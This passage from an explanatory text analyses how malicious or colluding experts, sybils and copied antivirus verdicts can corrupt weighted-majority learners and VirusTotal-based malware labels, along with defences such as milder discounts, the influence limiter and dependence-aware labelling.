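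A somewhat better fixed plan, the "ratio policy", mixes lies with the truth. For example, if the honest expert is right 75% of the time, the malicious expert lies once, tells the truth three times and repeats this for the first half of the stream. On average, the three true predictions win back the weight that the lie lost. In the second half, it lies every time. Etesami and colleagues calculated the exact best plan for several streams of 10 to 26 messages and found that the ratio policy's expected damage was very close to the best plan's, and in some cases the same.

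All of this assumes that the attacker knows the correct labels. A spammer knows that its own messages are spam, but a malicious vendor may be unsure about much of the other mail. Etesami and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an attacker with no information about the labels can do no better than toss a coin for each prediction.

### Lies that respond to the weights

An attacker who can watch the weights has a better option. Let p be the malicious expert's current share of the weight. The learner's expected loss on the next message is

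**1 − μ + μp after a lie, and (1 − μ)(1 − p) after the truth.**

The difference is exactly p, so a lie always does more immediate damage than the truth. But a lie lowers the share with probability μ, and the truth raises it with probability 1 − μ. The attacker has to weigh immediate damage against its influence over later messages.

Etesami and colleagues find the best adaptive policy by working backwards from the last message, comparing the two options for every share that the malicious expert could have. The share depends only on how often the malicious expert lied when the honest one was right, minus how often it told the truth when the honest one was wrong, so the number of possible shares grows in proportion to the number of messages. The whole calculation takes at most on the order of T³ steps. In their simulations, the best adaptive policy did more damage than the fixed plans, and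 the gap widened as the stream became longer.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a malicious expert can keep causing the extra damage indefinitely with a simple strategy. If weights halve after each error, the malicious expert lies while it holds 1/2 of the total weight. When the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's share drops to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings its share back to 1/2, and starts lying again.

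Compared with the honest expert's own average loss, each round of this cycle adds 1/2 to the learner's loss during the lying phase and saves 1/3 while the share recovers. The net gain for the attacker is 1/6. A cycle takes 1/(μ(1 − μ)) messages on average, so in the long run the learner's average loss per message is

**1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)/6.**

For an honest filter that is right 97% of the time, a cycle takes about 34 messages. Over 10,000 messages, the honest filter makes about 300 errors and the attack adds about 49 more.

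Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive policy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which for the same filter would be 591 errors in 10,000 messages. Their limit holds for every fixed discount, so it is loose for any particular one. With halving, the attacker cannot do much better than the simple strategy. Each time a lie lowers the share, the attacker must win the weight back before repeating that lie, and can gain at most 1/6 from each such fall and recovery. This limits the attacker to about 49 extra errors, apart from a final run of lies, which adds at most 1.26.

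The same calculation works for other discounts. The next table gives the extra errors for two experts that start with equal weights, when the honest one is right 97% of the time. A discount of 0.977 minimizes the regret bound for two experts and 10,000 messages.

| Discount factor | Always lying, any length of stream | Lying and recovering, 10,000 messages | Lying and recovering, 1,000,000 messages |
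|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 49 | 4,850 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 766 |
| 0.977 | 30 | 1.7 | 171 |

A mild discount lowers the malicious expert's weight slowly, so a run of lies does more damage before the expert loses its influence. A severe discount ends that run quickly, but it also sharply cuts the honest expert's weight after each mistake, which lets the malicious expert regain influence. An attacker can alternately lie and recover for most of the stream, then lie continuously at the end, so the total damage is roughly the sum of the two kinds. Over 10,000 messages, 0.9 would be the best of the three discounts against this attacker.

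An operator who chooses a severe discount in order to follow drift should therefore expect malicious experts to recover quickly too.

### How the loss function changes the best attack

The best attack also depends on how the learner measures its loss. Truong, Etesami and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Against Predictors*, studied the same kind of malicious expert with two loss functions. Under the log loss, the best adaptive strategy is to lie every time. This loss penalizes confident errors so heavily that the damage from a lie outweighs the influence the expert loses by lying.

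Under the absolute loss used above, they considered an attacker who values later damage less. With two experts, the attacker does best by telling the truth until its weight reaches a threshold and then lying. They calculated the exact threshold for an infinite stream.

An operator who looks only for experts with poor records would probably notice the first attacker but could miss the second, which has a better record than the honest expert during its truthful phase.

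### Why this does not contradict the regret bound

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that the multiplicative weights algorithm "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". The regret bound derived earlier seems to say otherwise, since it holds whatever the other experts do. The two results are compatible because the bound for a fixed discount does not keep the learner's extra loss small. When errors halve the weights and there are two experts, the bound becomes

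**learner's loss ≤ 1.39 × (best expert's loss + 1).**

The learner may lose about 39% more than the best expert, however long the stream lasts. An honest filter that errs on 3% of messages makes 300 errors in 10,000 messages and 30,000 in a million. The bound allows about 117 extra errors in the first case and about 11,600 in the second, while the attack adds 49 and 4,850. In the four-message example, the bound is 2.77 and always lying causes a loss of 2.03.

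If the honest expert never made a mistake, the malicious one could never recover its weight. Its lies would then add at most about 1.26 to the learner's total loss, close to the bound of 1.39.

The extra loss grows in proportion to the length of the stream unless the operator makes the discount milder for longer streams. Bayraktar and colleagues analyse a learner that does this automatically by multiplying the weight of an expert that is wrong on message t by e^(−h), where h = √(8 ln 2 / t). They prove that the learner's long-run average loss is 1 − μ, the same as the honest expert's, whatever the malicious expert does.

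Their proof uses the standard regret bound for a falling learning rate. Over T messages, the learner's expected loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most

**2√((T/2) ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8).**

This is about 118 errors for 10,000 messages and about 1,178 for a million. For the filter that errs on 3% of messages, the falling rate is therefore certain to beat halving only in streams of more than about 60,000 messages. In shorter streams, the falling rate's worst case could exceed the damage a single malicious expert can do to a learner that halves weights. The falling rate also makes the learner slow to follow drift late in a long stream.

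### Several experts under one plan

A plain majority vote among ten experts fails once an attacker controls six of them. Under multiplicative weights, one good honest expert may be enough, because the regret bound grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. But colluding experts can do more damage than a single malicious one by coordinating when they lie.

Suppose nine colluders and one honest filter start with equal weights, each error halves the weight of the expert that made it, and the honest filter's mistakes are at least ten messages apart. The colluders tell the truth until the honest filter makes a mistake. They then take turns lying on the next nine messages, one colluder per message. By then, each of the ten experts has made one more error, so their weights are equal again and the colluders can repeat the plan after the honest filter's next mistake.

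The honest filter's mistake adds 0.1 to the learner's loss, because that filter holds a tenth of the weight. The nine lies together add about 1.24. The learner therefore loses about 1.34 for every error the honest filter makes, or about 401 over a stream in which that filter makes 300 errors. The bound for ten experts and a discount of one half is about 421, so this simple plan comes close to the largest loss the bound allows.

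If the nine colluders instead always made the same prediction, they would act as one expert with nine times the weight, and lying and recovering would add only about 350 to the learner's loss. Colluders who divide up the lies do more damage because each lie puts only a small part of their combined weight at risk. They would also appear more independent to an operator who looks for experts that always agree.

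A milder discount again works well as a defence. With a discount factor of 0.958, the value tuned for ten experts and 10,000 messages, malicious experts who take turns lying add only about 6 errors to the honest filter's 300.

Etesami and colleagues simulated one malicious expert and four honest ones. When every honest expert was right half the time, the results were very close to those of a two-expert model, in which a single honest expert has the same accuracy and the same total weight as the four. When the honest experts' accuracies ranged from 30% to 70%, the model was a poorer approximation. Honest experts that do no better than chance on average are unusual, so these simulations provide little evidence about a pool of good filters.

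### Added identities

On a service that lets anyone register as an expert, an attacker can create many false identities, called sybils. Under a plain vote, 11 sybils outvote 10 honest experts. With multiplicative weights, adding 990 sybils to 10 honest experts raises the tuned regret limit over 10,000 messages from 107 errors to 186, as in the earlier example of adding useless experts.

The 990 sybils start with 99% of the weight. If they all lie from the first message, their combined share falls to one half after about 62 messages on which the honest filters are right, because the tuned discount for 1,000 experts is about 0.928. The sybils add about 62 errors in total, nearly all within the first hundred or so messages, when the operator is probably still checking the system closely.

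The sybils can do better by waiting to attack. Suppose the honest filters are equally good copies of an open-source program such as SpamBayes, trained on similar mail. The attacker can run the same program behind all 990 identities. If the sybils make the same mistakes as the honest filters, they lose weight at the same rate, so they still hold 99% of the total weight after thousands of messages.

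Copies of a good filter are harmless until their owner misuses them. If the rival firm from the earlier example wants to block a particular bid, it can have all 990 copies label that message as spam. The learner then blocks the message with a probability of about 99%.

### Spending the permitted errors on a few messages

The regret bound still holds under this attack because it limits only the total number of errors, as with the focused attack on SpamBayes. Each lie reduces the weight of each sybil by about 7%, so the group keeps more than half of the total weight for about 62 targeted messages. That may be more than enough if the company receives one important bid a week.

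An attacker may not need any sybils if it controls an unusually accurate expert. Suppose a company uses nine honest filters that each err on 3% of messages and a vendor that makes no mistakes. After 5,000 messages, each honest filter has made 150 errors and, at a discount of 0.958, the vendor holds about 98.6% of the weight. If someone bribes the vendor to mislabel one bid, the learner will almost certainly follow. The vendor could lie about 150 messages that the other filters label correctly before its record was no better than theirs.

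In this case the malicious vendor is also the best expert in hindsight. The learner has low regret and makes fewer errors than it would without the vendor, so the operator would not discover the missing bid from either figure. The operator would have to look at the vendor's mistakes individually and ask who benefited from them.

Assigning larger losses to important messages may help a little. If an error on a bid counts as 1 and an error on ordinary mail as 0.1, a lie about a bid reduces an expert's weight as much as ten ordinary mistakes. But the operator has to recognise the important messages in advance, and a vendor with a long lead can still lie several times before losing its influence.

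The operator can also limit the influence of unknown experts by giving them less starting weight. Suppose ten verified filters share 90% of the starting weight and 990 self-registered sybils share the other 10%. If all the experts are equally accurate, the sybils can sway a targeted message with a probability of 10%, compared with 99% if every expert started with the same weight.

With a discount of 0.958, the regret bound relative to a verified filter is about 110 errors over 10,000 messages, only slightly more than the 107 for ten filters without sybils. The bound relative to a self-registered expert is higher, at about 268, so if a newcomer is honest and much better than the verified filters, the learner takes longer to shift weight to it. Sybils that outperform the verified filters can also gain more than their original 10% of the total weight.

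### The influence limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposed a different rule for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other users' ratings. Under this rule, a new rater has almost no influence and has to earn more by improving the predictions.

The system predicts how one target, either a single user or a group that receives the same recommendations, will rate an item. Raters arrive one after another, and the system updates its prediction after each rating. When the target later rates the item, the system works backwards through the sequence. A rater earns credit if its rating moved the prediction closer to the target's own rating, and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away.

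The operator chooses n, the number of false identities to guard against, and c, the total damage it will accept from them. The system then limits each rater's effect on the next item so that

**largest possible harm ≤ credit earned so far + c/n.**

Because the credit here already includes earlier losses, a rater can do at most c/n of net damage over all items, and n sybils together can do at most c. Resnick and Sami prove this under mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy, without assuming that any particular share of the raters is honest.

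Suppose that, for a spam filter, n is 1,000, c is 1, and the error is the distance between the prediction and the correct label. A new expert may move the prediction by at most 0.001. If it moves the prediction in the right direction, it earns 0.001 of credit and may move the next one by up to 0.002. The limit doubles with each further helpful correction, so after ten in a row the expert can move a prediction all the way from one label to the other.

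If the operator guards against a million sybils, the same expert starts at 0.000001 and needs 20 corrections. An honest expert that sometimes makes mistakes takes longer because it loses credit for each one. It also gains no credit on messages that earlier experts already classified correctly.

The guarantee also makes the system discard some information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that this loss is at most of the order of log(n/c) for each genuine rater, and that any system with the same guarantee must have a loss of at least that order in the worst case. Until a rater has rated many items, the system cannot reliably tell an informed rater from one who guesses at random, so it has to restrict both.

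No useful system can therefore resist an unlimited number of sybils, because to do so it would have to ignore everyone. An operator who lets anyone register needs to make it hard to create many identities, for example by charging for accounts or verifying them.

### How far the limiter stops targeted attacks

The influence limiter would greatly weaken the 990 copies of SpamBayes. A copy that gives its advice after an honest filter has moved the prediction changes little and earns little credit. But a copy that always submits its advice first would earn the credit and leave the honest filter with almost none, so the operator would have to stop sybils from choosing when they submit.

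Even then, the rule does not protect any single item. Resnick and Sami limit net damage over all items because a fixed limit on every item would waste more information from good raters. An expert that has earned 20 units of credit can use them to reverse about 20 predictions. A malicious vendor could still hide the rival's bid if it had first improved other predictions by at least as much as the damage, less its small starting allowance.

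This may be acceptable for a website that recommends films, since users gain more from the useful ratings than they lose from the dishonest ones. But a thousand correct verdicts on newsletters do little to make up for a company's loss of a contract.

The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. A rating can change how the system interprets later ratings, and the limiter does not count the resulting errors against the rater. Resnick and Sami consider such attacks a greater threat in recommender systems than in markets, because the attacker can often work out how a well-known algorithm will respond. They leave a defence to future work.

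The limiter scores raters by one target's preferences, but users may disagree about what makes a rating good. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposes a protocol for a whole community whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users.

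## Antivirus engines that copied one another's verdicts

Experts can fail together without colluding if some of them copy the others. Antivirus engines, the scanning programs inside antivirus products, are a real example. VirusTotal, an online service, runs each submitted file through dozens of engines from different companies and publishes every verdict. Developers of malware classifiers often use these verdicts to label their training data, so each engine is an expert whose advice affects what the classifier learns.

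VirusTotal reports each engine's verdict separately. *MH-1M* (2025) gives the example of a developer who sees that 34 of 72 engines flagged a file and then has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them labelled a file malicious if even one engine flagged it, 15 required at least five detections, and only four required detections from at least half of the engines.

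### The 2010 experiment

In January 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told journalists in Moscow about a test it had run on VirusTotal. *On the way to better testing*, published on the company's research blog, Securelist, describes the test. Kaspersky staff created 20 harmless files and set their engine to flag ten of them as malicious. Over the next few days they uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again. After ten days, engines from up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Reuters reported the same main figures in 2015.

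KrebsOnSecurity (2015) seems to confuse two tests when it attributes the ten files to a German computer magazine. According to Securelist, the magazine's test came first and used one clean file, which Kaspersky falsely flagged at the magazine's request. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Some of the 14 companies may not have copied Kaspersky. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of the false alarms probably came from aggressive heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious files). Researchers at ESET, a rival company, added in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one labelled them all merely "suspicious". Kaspersky's account gives no results for the ten files that the company did not flag, which could have shown how many false alarms occur when there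 is no false verdict to copy.

Kaspersky blamed the copying on product tests. Testers often used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, and relied partly on other scanners' verdicts to decide which were malicious. A company that correctly passed a harmless file could therefore get a worse score than one that copied a false alarm. The ESET researchers thought the real problem was that people failed to validate the files. Researchers from the two companies later said in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that they agreed on all the major points.

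A cascade may also start with an honest mistake. Boris Sharov, the head of another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory, where seven products flagged them. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web itself never had. Sharov was recalling a test from more than three years earlier, and the article gives no data from it.

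### The 2015 allegations and the altered files

*Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), a Reuters article from August 2015, reports allegations that are separate from the 2010 experiment. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said that for more than ten years, and most heavily between 2009 and 2013, the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

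Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied conducting such a campaign and described the 2010 experiment as a one-time test with harmless files. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails, the company repeated the denial and said the emails might not be genuine. Its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that an unknown party had carried out a coordinated attack on the company itself. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the 2013 attack on Microsoft described below.

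Whoever was responsible, several companies described much the same attack. Someone inserted malicious code into a common, legitimate file and submitted the altered copy to VirusTotal, which shares samples with antivirus companies. Their engines flagged the altered copy and then legitimate files that closely resembled it. In November 2012, Kaspersky's products wrongly flagged files from the gaming platform Steam, the Mail.ru game centre and the messaging program QQ. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer code, and its researchers later found thousands of altered files.

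This attack works even if no company copies another's verdicts, because the same samples reach all of them. It resembles the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, in which correctly labelled spam trained the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. The altered files contained malicious code, so checking their labels would not have prevented the false alarms.

### One false verdict among 15 engines

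Suppose a developer labels files by majority vote among 15 engines. Eight of them copy a ninth, while the other six analyse files themselves. If an attacker gets the ninth engine to flag a harmless file, the eight that copy it flag the file too. The developer then labels the file as malware by 9 votes to 6, because one false verdict appears as nine separate findings.

Copying also makes accidental errors more common. Suppose every engine that does its own analysis wrongly flags 5% of harmless files, independently of the others. The table compares three cases.

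| Engines and combining rule | Engines an attacker must capture | Harmless files labelled malicious by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 15 independent engines, majority vote | 8 | about 1 in 5.5 million |
| Leader, 8 followers and 6 others, majority vote | 1 | 1 in 20 |
| Leader and followers share one vote, majority of 7 votes | 4 | about 1 in 5,200 |

In the second case the leader always decides the result, so the vote is no more accurate than the leader alone. In the third, the developer has recognised the copies and combined them into one vote.

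If only five detections are required for a malicious label, the leader and four followers are enough, even when all six independent engines judge the file clean. In the 2010 experiment, a file flagged by Kaspersky and 14 other companies would have counted as malware under any threshold up to 15.

Waiting before labelling a file gives engines time to recognise new malware, but it also gives them time to copy one another's false alarms. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public data set for testing malware classifiers, labels a file benign only if no product detects it in a new scan at least 30 days after the file was first submitted.

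A classifier trained on the resulting labels can also learn to copy the leader's verdicts. Krisiloff's *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once* describes VirusTotal as a tempting source of training labels for antivirus products that use machine learning, and warns that its public verdicts create a feedback loop. If the developer's new classifier learned the leader's mistake and joined the 15 engines, the vote would become 10 to 6.

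### How closely real engines agree

Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured this dependence by scanning 14,423 Windows files every day from August 2018 to September 2019. They compared the verdict histories of 65 engines and found that 16 of them fell into five groups, each with nearly identical histories. The largest group was GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, any two of these six had almost the same history on 98% of the files. Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines formed a second group, and the other three groups were pairs of engines with the same owner or underlying engine.

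About half of the files had a clean verdict from every engine on the first day, so some of this agreement probably comes from files that were easy to classify. But the other 49 engines scanned the same files without forming such close groups.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often an engine changed its verdict within a week after another engine made the same change. F-Secure and Comodo were among those that often followed others, but no engine led all the rest. Real dependence therefore seems to involve several overlapping groups rather than one leader, as in the example. It also varies by file type. In a smaller test on 2,071 Android apps, F-Secure and Comodo tended to lead, so a developer could not rely on one fixed list of followers.

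Similar timing does not prove copying because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, two engines may respond to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reports that their study found widespread label copying, which is a stronger conclusion than they drew. The causes of similar timing are hard to establish from outside because most engines return little more than a malware name, as *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) notes.

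Engines can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same shortcut, such as treating obfuscated code as malicious. Obfuscation scrambles a program's code to make it harder to analyse, and legitimate developers use it to protect their software. Zhu and colleagues created 80 harmless files by obfuscating two programs. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Two original programs are a small sample, but the result suggests that an attacker might trigger many false alarms without taking control of any engine.

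Engines may also miss the same malware. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from experts' technical reports and checks what the engines found. More than 42 engines detected every sample of the Android malware family Cookiethief, but no engine detected some samples of the Gigabud family. If those samples remained undetected for 30 days, a developer who followed EMBER2024's rule would label them benign.

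Some newer labelling methods try to account for dependence. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for naming malware families, groups products with a known connection, such as a shared owner or a licensed engine. If several products in a group supply the same term, they count as one vote. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious only if at least five products without known relationships detect it.

Both methods depend on knowing how the engines are related, and ClarAVy's developers acknowledge that some causes of correlation are poorly understood. Suppose the developer in the example knows about only four of the leader's eight followers. Those four and the leader count once, but the other four still count separately. A single false verdict from the leader therefore produces five apparently unrelated detections, enough for a malicious label.

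### Weighting engines by estimated reliability

A developer can also give more weight to engines that seem more accurate. *Better Malware Ground Truth*, a 2015 paper by Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, estimates each engine's reliability without true labels. Several of its authors had also worked on the proposal for per-family malware classifiers.

1. Guess each file's label, for example by majority vote.
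2. Estimate each engine's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the guessed labels.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to engines with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their model on 279,327 programs that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. The model was consistently more accurate than every unweighted rule that labels a file malicious once a set number of engines detect it.

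However, the model assumes that the engines err independently, and copying can make it give more weight to less accurate engines. Suppose the 15 engines label 1,000 files. The leader is wrong on 50, and each of the six independent engines is wrong on 30 others. The first majority vote always matches the leader, so the leader and its followers appear to make no mistakes. Each independent engine appears to make 80, because its 30 real errors are added to the 50 files on which it correctly disagreed with the leader. The method then gives the leader's group even more weight, so later rounds never correct the group's mistakes.

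True labels would correct the estimated error rates to 5% for the leader's group and 3% for the others, but the leader's group would still outvote the six more accurate engines. If errors were independent, the right weight for an engine with error rate e would be ln((1 − e)/e), which is about 2.9 for each engine in the leader's group and 3.5 for each independent one. When the two sides disagree, the group's nine votes total about 26.5 and the six independent votes total about 20.9. If the group counted as one vote, its total would fall to 2.9 and the independent engines would win.

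The regret bound for Hedge, by contrast, does not require independent experts. If the scoring labels are trustworthy, engines that copy the leader lose weight whenever the leader errs. Over 10,000 files at the same error rates, the leader makes 500 errors and the best independent engine makes 300, while Hedge would make at most about 416 in expectation. This guarantee disappears if the developer takes the scoring labels from the engines' majority vote, because the leader would then be scored as making no errors.

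Kantchelian and colleagues' evaluation may also hide copied mistakes. They judged their method's labels against a ground truth derived from later verdicts, and Zhu and colleagues criticise them for assuming that verdicts stabilise after four weeks. If followers copy a false alarm and nobody corrects it, the ground truth will contain the same mistake. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method resists a captured leader.

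### Defences and combined scanners in use

Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict unchecked. AVG's former technology chief said the company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, with the last in early 2013. He said they stopped after AVG added filters and improved its detection engine. Kaspersky also said it had improved its algorithms. These statements included no test results, and the waves might have ended because the attacker gave up.

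A more recent system combines scanners that look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares VirusTotal, a static analysis tool and a scanner called SkillSpector on about 67,000 skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 82% of these had a warning from only one, and 468 had warnings from all three. Agreement between any two scanners was only slightly better than chance.

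The scanners disagree partly because they examine different risks. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector issued warnings for 6.8% of them. A clean result from one scanner may mean that it doesn't look for that kind of threat, as with a family classifier that abstains. Requiring two of the three scanners to agree would let through 82% of the skills with any warning, while blocking every skill with a warning would block more than half of the registry.

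Low agreement makes widespread copying among the three scanners unlikely, but it does not show how they would respond to a coordinated attack. VirusTotal counts as one scanner here, so a false verdict copied among its engines could still corrupt one of the three results. An attacker could also write a skill that avoids all three kinds of warning. To test for both problems, the registry's operator could submit disguised malicious skills and harmless ones designed to trigger false alarms, then track each scanner's verdicts over several weeks. Submitting similar skills without the planted features would show which verdicts those features had changed. Kaspersky's published results do not include this comparison.
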